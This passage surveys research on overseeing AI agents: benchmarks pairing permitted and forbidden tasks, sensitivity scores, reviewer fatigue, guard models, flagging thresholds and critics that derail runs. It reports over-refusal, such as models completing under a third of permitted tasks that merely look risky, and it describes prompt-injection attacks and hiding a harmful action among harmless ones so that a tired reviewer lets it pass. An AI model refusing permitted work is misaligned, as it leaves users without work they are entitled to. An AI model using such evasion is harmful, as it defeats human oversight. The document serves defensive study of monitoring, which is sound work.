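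Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, tested how well agents distinguish actions that look dangerous from actions they aren't allowed to take. They built 1,000 families of four tasks. Within a family, the tasks share the same tools and much the same workflow, but differ in how risky they look and whether the agent has permission:

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Looks routine | Ordinary work | Disguised harmful task |
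| Looks risky | Legitimate but alarming task | Openly harmful task |

The agent may discover the deciding fact only during the run, for example when it looks up who owns a file. A language model simulates the tools' responses, and automatic judges examine both the agent's actions and the final state. When people scored the same runs on the judges' four-point scales, their scores were within one point of the judges' scores in 91.0% of cases for helpfulness and 96.7% for risk.

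The team changed the scenarios instead of the actions, and used labels for what each task permitted. These are the results for five of the 17 systems they tested:

| System | Alarming but permitted tasks completed | Disguised forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
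| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5 avoided nearly all the forbidden actions but completed fewer than a third of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Some of those failures may be ordinary mistakes. But for 16 of the 17 systems, the most common way to fail a matched pair of tasks was to handle the forbidden one safely and fail the permitted one. Newer models may do better.

Nobody has calculated sensitivity scores for these tasks, but the score would probably have a similar weakness. If two tasks share the same state and proposed action and differ only in what the user is allowed to do, their scores must be equal, so no threshold can separate them. In practice, the tasks in a family also differ in details such as a file's destination, so a score might partly separate them, though not because it measures permission.

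Evidence from the run can directly help an agent judge whether an action is permitted. Yang and colleagues trained a small model that revises the agent's reasoning just before it acts, based on what the run has revealed so far. With these revisions, agents across ten systems completed on average 18.2 percentage points more of the tasks that looked alarming but were permitted, and safely handled 5.4 points more of the forbidden tasks that were disguised.

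Whether an action is safe can also depend on circumstances outside it. *AURA-Eval* edits one feature of a scenario at a time and asks a model what it would do next. When the edit removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of the responses that had been safe became unsafe. A command that is reasonable if a colleague will confirm it may be reckless if it runs immediately, and editing the command wouldn't reveal the difference.

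### A fair test

To test the score fairly, researchers could record the actions that several agents propose and have every method judge the same ones. The main comparison would include these methods:

| Method | Information it uses | Sandbox runs per action |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rule | Whether the action is mutating or irreversible | 0 |
| Model judge | The request, the conversation and the command | 0 |
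| One observed run | The effects of the proposed action | 1 |
| Sensitivity score | The effects of the action and ten alternatives | 11 |
| Score plus observed run | The score and the action's own effects | 11 |

The plain rule needs a careful definition. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs that included 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A rule that requires confirmation before every write would have applied to 18 of those 29 actions. Their own rule also requires confirmation for web requests to unapproved destinations once the agent has read any data, since such requests can send the data out. It would have applied to all 29. In 1,209 harmless runs, the first rule would have required 1,895 confirmations and theirs 1,904. A fair test should include both rules, as well as web requests that look like reading but can leak data.

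**Equal compute.** The sensitivity score uses eleven sandbox runs, which gives it an advantage unrelated to its formula. To match it, the method that observes a single run could use ten more to look for delayed harm, for example by restarting services or moving the clock forward. The judge could use the equivalent compute for longer reasoning or several independent votes. CASEL is a useful model because it gave most of its competing rules the same amount of compute and used the same random draw for each action under every rule, so no rule benefited from luck. The plain rule can't use extra compute, so the researchers should also report how each method performs with its normal amount.

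The test should include several kinds of task. The dangerous tasks and safe twins used for Caper should be among them, but they would be an unfair test of the sensitivity score on their own. The dangerous tasks hide the harm inside a tool, so most edited commands would still run the tool and do the same damage. The score would probably be low for both a dangerous task and its safe twin, while one observed run would reveal the difference.

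The test therefore also needs actions in which an agent has made a mistake, such as updating the wrong one of two similar records. The SABER benchmark could supply some. Hu and colleagues based part of it on earlier work in which the danger comes from the agent's own choice of arguments, order of steps or destructive operations. Task families like those in AgentBoundary would cover permission.

People should label each proposed action as harmful or harmless without seeing any method's score. They should also check the tasks for missing details. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed τ-Bench and found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail, such as which of two credit cards to use. An agent that picks the card the benchmark didn't expect in such a task hasn't really made a mistake.

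The researchers should choose the edit rules, weights and outcome measures before the test, using separate tasks. If they use labelled failures to do this, they can no longer call the score label-free. They can set the threshold from harmless actions alone, as Lee and Har did with successful runs. With 50 harmless actions, the threshold would be the 49th lowest score, which should keep false alarms to about 5% if later harmless actions are similar.

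Calculating the score only from placebo replays would show whether the edits contribute anything. If this version predicts harmful actions equally well, the full score is probably detecting unstable tasks.

The researchers should report recall and precision (the share of a method's flags that are correct) separately for lost data, disclosures, misdirected payments, outages and unauthorised access. A score based on lost files might find most bad deletions but none of the disclosures, and an average across these harms would hide this.

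Precision also depends on how common harm is. Suppose a method flags 80% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. In a test with 100 of each, it raises 85 flags and 80 are correct, a precision of 94%. If only 1 action in 100 is harmful, then 10,000 actions produce 80 correct flags and 495 false ones, and precision falls to 14%. The researchers should therefore also estimate precision at a realistic rate of harm.

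Estimating recall for each type of harm takes a fair number of examples. If a method finds 16 of 20 bad payments, its true recall could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. With 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. Comparing two methods on the same actions takes fewer examples, because only the actions on which they disagree count. If two equally good methods disagreed about 20 harmful actions, one would be right on 15 or more of them by chance about 4% of the time.

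The most important test is whether adding the sensitivity score to a single observed run catches more harmful actions at the same false alarm rate. If it doesn't, the ten alternatives aren't worth running. If it catches more misdirected payments but no more of any other kind of harmful action, an overseer should run alternatives only for payment tools.

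## Deciding what to do with a flagged action

When the check flags an action, the overseer can block it, ask a person, send it back to the agent with a reason, or run a safer action instead. The right response depends partly on how many flags are false alarms, and correct payments alone could cause many false alarms.

### Blocking the action or asking a person

A permanent block suits actions that the agent should never take on its own. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves actions instead of the user, permanently blocks sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. A high sensitivity score alone is a weak reason for a permanent block, because the score does not reflect what the user asked for.

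A person can supply that missing information, but only if they read the question. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's 2026 report on how it built auto mode, and the company later put the figure at 97%. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

Anthropic ran a coding experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They might have been more careful with their own files than they were in the test environment.

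If people tire this quickly, asking them to review every action can be less safe than asking them to review only some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each additional review until reliability reaches 20%. When the system sent all 125 proposed actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the 64% that looked riskiest, 42% got through. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, and Anthropic's testers suggest that real reviewers miss a lot even when they are fresh.

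An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a harmful action among harmless ones. Turan simulated this attack with 50 harmless actions. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the system asked about 88% of routine actions, and never when it asked about 26% of them.

People do object to some of what they are asked to approve. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. An overseer could use the nearby alternatives to write a question that the reviewer can't answer with a simple yes, such as whether the refund is for order 1042 or 1043. Nobody appears to have tested whether this makes reviewers more careful.

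### Sending the action back or replacing it

When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and prompts the user. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the task. This matters in long sessions, where false alarms are more likely. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls, and at that rate a session with 200 calls has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm.

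Caper also returns a reason when it blocks an action. In one test, Wu and colleagues gave an agent a deployment tool that secretly overwrote a source file. After Caper blocked the tool, the agent read the deployment script and copied the files itself, which left the source code intact.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, built a guard model that can let an action proceed, refuse it, or return feedback and request a revised plan. They tested it with four agents on tasks where an attacker had added instructions to the user's request or to a tool's output. They also tried a guard that only rates each action as safe or unsafe. These are averages over the four agents and both kinds of attack:

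| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 28.5% |
| Rates actions as safe or unsafe | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Can also request a revision | 10.4% | 68.6% |

Requesting revisions let slightly more attacks through but saved most of the users' tasks. The guards were also trained differently, so the extra option may not explain the whole difference. The revising guard learned from labelled runs, but an overseer that flags actions without labels could also return feedback. For the delete command, the feedback might be a warning that omitting one path element would remove the application, with a request to check the path or move the logs instead.

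Sometimes the test finds a better action. In the disk example, moving the logs frees the same space and has a sensitivity score of zero. But the overseer shouldn't automatically run the alternative with the lowest score, because a command that fails when its directory doesn't exist may also score zero, and it frees no space. A replacement has to achieve the user's goal and do little damage.

Most edit rules won't produce such a replacement, because they imitate mistakes. Changing order 1042 to 1043 gives an action that is just as sensitive as the original and probably wrong. Substituting a tool is more promising, but the user may have had a reason for the original choice. For example, archiving logs instead of deleting them defeats the purpose if they contain personal data that the company must delete. It is usually better to suggest the alternative to the agent or the user than to run it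 without telling them.

### Setting a threshold without failure labels

An overseer without failure labels can't measure how many harmful actions a threshold would catch. There are still three practical ways to choose one.

The simplest method is a fixed review budget. If the staff can review *M* of the day's *N* actions, they review the *M* with the highest scores. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies the review of language models' answers, notes that only the order of the scores matters for this method. The staff would review the same actions if every score were doubled, so the scores don't have to be probabilities.

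But an agent can't wait until the evening for a ranking, so the overseer has to set the cutoff from past scores. If there are usually 2,000 actions a day and time for 20 reviews, the cutoff is the score that 1% of recent actions exceeded. The number of flags will then vary from day to day. A budget limits the workload, but it doesn't ensure that harmful actions are caught or that flagged actions are harmful. If an agent proposes 60 harmful actions in one day, 20 reviews will miss at least 40 of them even if the ranking is perfect, and if it proposes none, all 20 flags will be false alarms.

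Some reviews are also worth more than others. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on whether the output is likely to be wrong, whether a review could help, how much is at stake and what the review costs. For example, a reviewer who can't see the customer's message can't tell whether order 1042 is the right one, so reviewing that refund wastes part of the review budget.

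Alternatively, the overseer could rank actions within each tool and flag the top 2% of deletions, the top 2% of payments, and so on. This avoids comparing scores in files with scores in dollars, which have no common scale. It also keeps payments from filling the whole review budget if nearly all of them score high. But this method can't show which tools deserve more attention, so it flags the same percentage of calls to a harmless calendar tool as to the payments tool.

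*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) shows why a single threshold for everything can fail. In one of its tests, attackers tried to change particular arguments in an agent's tool calls. A single threshold kept violations to 2.9% of all arguments, under the 10% limit, but let through every argument the attackers had targeted. Separate thresholds for each type of argument let none of those through. These thresholds came from labelled examples, but a single threshold set without labels would have the same problem.

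The overseer can also set a maximum acceptable loss, such as $200 and no application files, and flag any action for which some alternative would exceed it. This rule needs no past data and is easy to explain. It limits the damage from each slip on the list, but not the total loss from repeated slips. Suppose a company processes 10,000 refunds a month, and the check lets through those where a slip would lose at most $200. The company could lose up to $4,000 a month if the agent slips once in 500 refunds, and up to $40,000 if it slips once in 50.

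*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes conformal risk control, a statistical method that adjusts a threshold to keep the average loss below a limit. The method requires examples whose losses are already known, and its guarantee depends on later cases resembling them. A very low tolerance for missed catastrophes can also tire the reviewer again with too many questions. When Turan counted a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a false alarm, the policy with the lowest loss was to ask about almost everything.

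### How many flags are correct

Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks that Wu and colleagues built, and blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. Suppose a detector has the same rates for individual actions, and 1% of an agent's actions are harmful. Out of 10,000 actions:

- 100 are harmful, and the detector flags about 84 of them.
- 9,900 are safe, and the detector flags 99 of them.

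So 84.3 of 183.3 flags are correct, or about 46%. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, the figure falls to about 8%.

The 46% is also uncertain, because the 1.0% comes from a single false alarm among 102 safe tasks. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. Across that range, the share of correct flags would fall from 83% to 14%.

Flags that are right 46% of the time may be good enough when each one leads to a short review, since a person would stop 84 harmful actions by reading 183 requests. Ending the run at every flag would be much worse, because the system would abandon 99 pieces of legitimate work.

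### When intervening makes agents worse

Even a gentler intervention can ruin a run that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox: Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that predicts whether an agent's run will fail. The critic had a strong AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks.

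They then let the critic intervene up to three times per run. When it put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a general warning. They tried each method with and without correcting the critic's overconfidence, giving four versions:

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success without critic | Success with critic |
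|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

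No version improved results on HotPotQA, whose questions need several facts, or on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. The critic helped slightly on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks that the agents usually failed.

In all the derailed runs, the agent would otherwise have succeeded within its first two steps. In one, the agent had to name the star of the sitcom *Roseanne* who is in *Scream 2*. It had the answer immediately, but the critic intervened and the agent began to search instead. The search triggered more interventions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA, the share of runs without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

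Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, success stayed between 43% and 54% across six thresholds from 40% to 90%. Intervening equally often but at random gave 49%. Even a perfect critic that intervened only in runs heading for failure would have raised success from 57% to just 65%.

The result depends on two rates. Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it derails. The change in the success rate is

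Δ = *p* · *r* − (1 − *p*) · *d*.

This is positive when *p* · *r* > (1 − *p*) · *d*. Adding *p* · *d* to both sides gives *p* · (*d* + *r*) > *d*, so intervention helps only if

*p* > *d* / (*d* + *r*).

If intervention derails good runs as often as it rescues bad ones, the chance of failure has to exceed 50% for intervention to help. For MiniMax-M2.1, Vasudev and colleagues report *d* as 35% and *r* as 12%, which puts the break-even point at about 75%. They also report a ratio of 7.3 to 1 for this model, the worst in their paper, but they explain it as the number of tasks derailed for each task rescued. That isn't the same as the ratio of *d* to *r*, which would have to be 7.3 to put the break-even point at 7.3 / 8.3, or about 88%.

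The same formula applies to a group of flagged actions if *p* is the share of flags that are correct and the other two rates come from flagged runs. At 46%, an intervention that derails as often as it rescues would do slightly more harm than good. But the formula treats a derailed task and a prevented failure as equally important. If preventing one harmful action is worth derailing *k* tasks, the condition becomes

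*p* > *d* / (*d* + *k* · *r*).

With *k* = 50 and the 7.3 to 1 ratio, the break-even point falls from 88% to about 13%. Interrupting an agent may therefore make sense when it is about to delete a database, but not when it might answer a quiz question incorrectly.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without intervention before using it more widely. For Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, this trial gave a failure rate of 89%, a rescue rate of 12% and a derailment rate of 56%. The failure rate was above the break-even point of 82%, so the trial correctly predicted that intervention would help. But only about one run in ten succeeded, so the estimate of the derailment rate is based on few runs.

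Such a trial requires labels that record which runs succeeded. An overseer with no examples of harm can still measure one side of the trade-off by running the check on ordinary, harmless tasks and counting how many the agent no longer completes.

### Blocking on predicted risk

In their study of predictive safeguards, Zhao and colleagues also tested what happens when a predictor can block actions. The agent received the predictor's feedback and had to revise each blocked action. The table compares four agents without and with this gate. For the office tasks it gives scores out of 100 for obeying the rules and for completing the work. For the household tasks it gives the share that the agent completed safely:

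| Agent | Office: obeying rules | Office: completion | Household: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

All four agents obeyed the office rules better, but three completed less of the work. In the household tasks, only Gemini completed more tasks safely.

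The team then changed the feedback to test whether the agents were using it. In one version, they kept the decision to block or allow but replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark about the folders in the workspace. Qwen's score for obeying the rules rose further, from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM also obeyed the rules better and completed less when the explanation was irrelevant, corrupted or missing. Gemini did worse on both scores.

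For Qwen and GLM, much of the safety gain seems to come from blocking the action, while a clear explanation helps the agent finish the task. Safety scores can also rise because an agent does less. When the team reversed the predictor's judgments, so that the gate blocked what the predictor considered safe, Gemini scored 100 for obeying the rules and 4.7 for completing tasks.

Repeated revision can also let a dangerous action through. In one household task, an agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked this and advised switching off the strip, but the simulation didn't allow that. The agent proposed pouring again. This time the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the action through, and the run failed its safety check. An overseer should therefore keep blocking an action until the danger is gone.

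Low scores can mislead an agent too. In another run, an agent asked the predictor about a compliance report, got a risk score of zero, and took this as support for filing it. The benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule. Telling the agent why an action was stopped may be better than telling it that an action scored low.

### Supervisors that replace an action

Canale and Soulis tested the remaining response, replacing the action, in the live part of ReplayRCA. A language model supervised recorded runs one step at a time, without seeing how they ended. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it could let the agent proceed or substitute an action of its own, but it could substitute only once per run. Of the 87 recorded runs, 62 had ended in failure and 25 in success.

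The effect is the change in the success rate after subtracting the placebo replays, in percentage points. The net score averages this over all 87 runs and deducts 5 points for each intervention:

| Supervisor | Effect on failing runs | False alarms in 25 good runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | 2 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 3 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 1 | +21.7 |
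| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 8 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 3 | +18.1 |

These interventions did almost no damage to good runs, unlike the interventions by Vasudev and colleagues' critic. The supervisors could intervene only once, only before an irreversible action, and had to supply a specific replacement. On good runs, they mostly replaced the agent's refund or email with a different one, and the agent still completed the task. A sensitivity check would also intervene only before mutating actions, so it may derail fewer runs than a critic that can interrupt the first step.

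Four of the supervisors also took the other part of the test, in which they saw the whole failed run and then chose one correction. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at this, with an effect of 45.2 points, but its live interventions on the same runs had an effect of only 30.6 points. For the other three models, the differences between the two parts were small enough to be due to chance.

GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. After reading the right document, the agent still makes the later decision itself and can repeat its mistake. Choosing a supervisor by how well it explains past failures could therefore be misleading, although the result is clear for only one model.

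The net scores also depend on the mix of runs, since 71% were heading for failure. GPT-6 Luna raised false alarms in 8 of the 25 good runs. With 5 points deducted for each, the penalty averaged 1.6 points per good run. On failing runs, it gained 27.9 points after the same penalty. If we ignore its tiny effect on the outcome of good runs, its interventions lower the net score when fewer than about 5% of runs are heading for failure.
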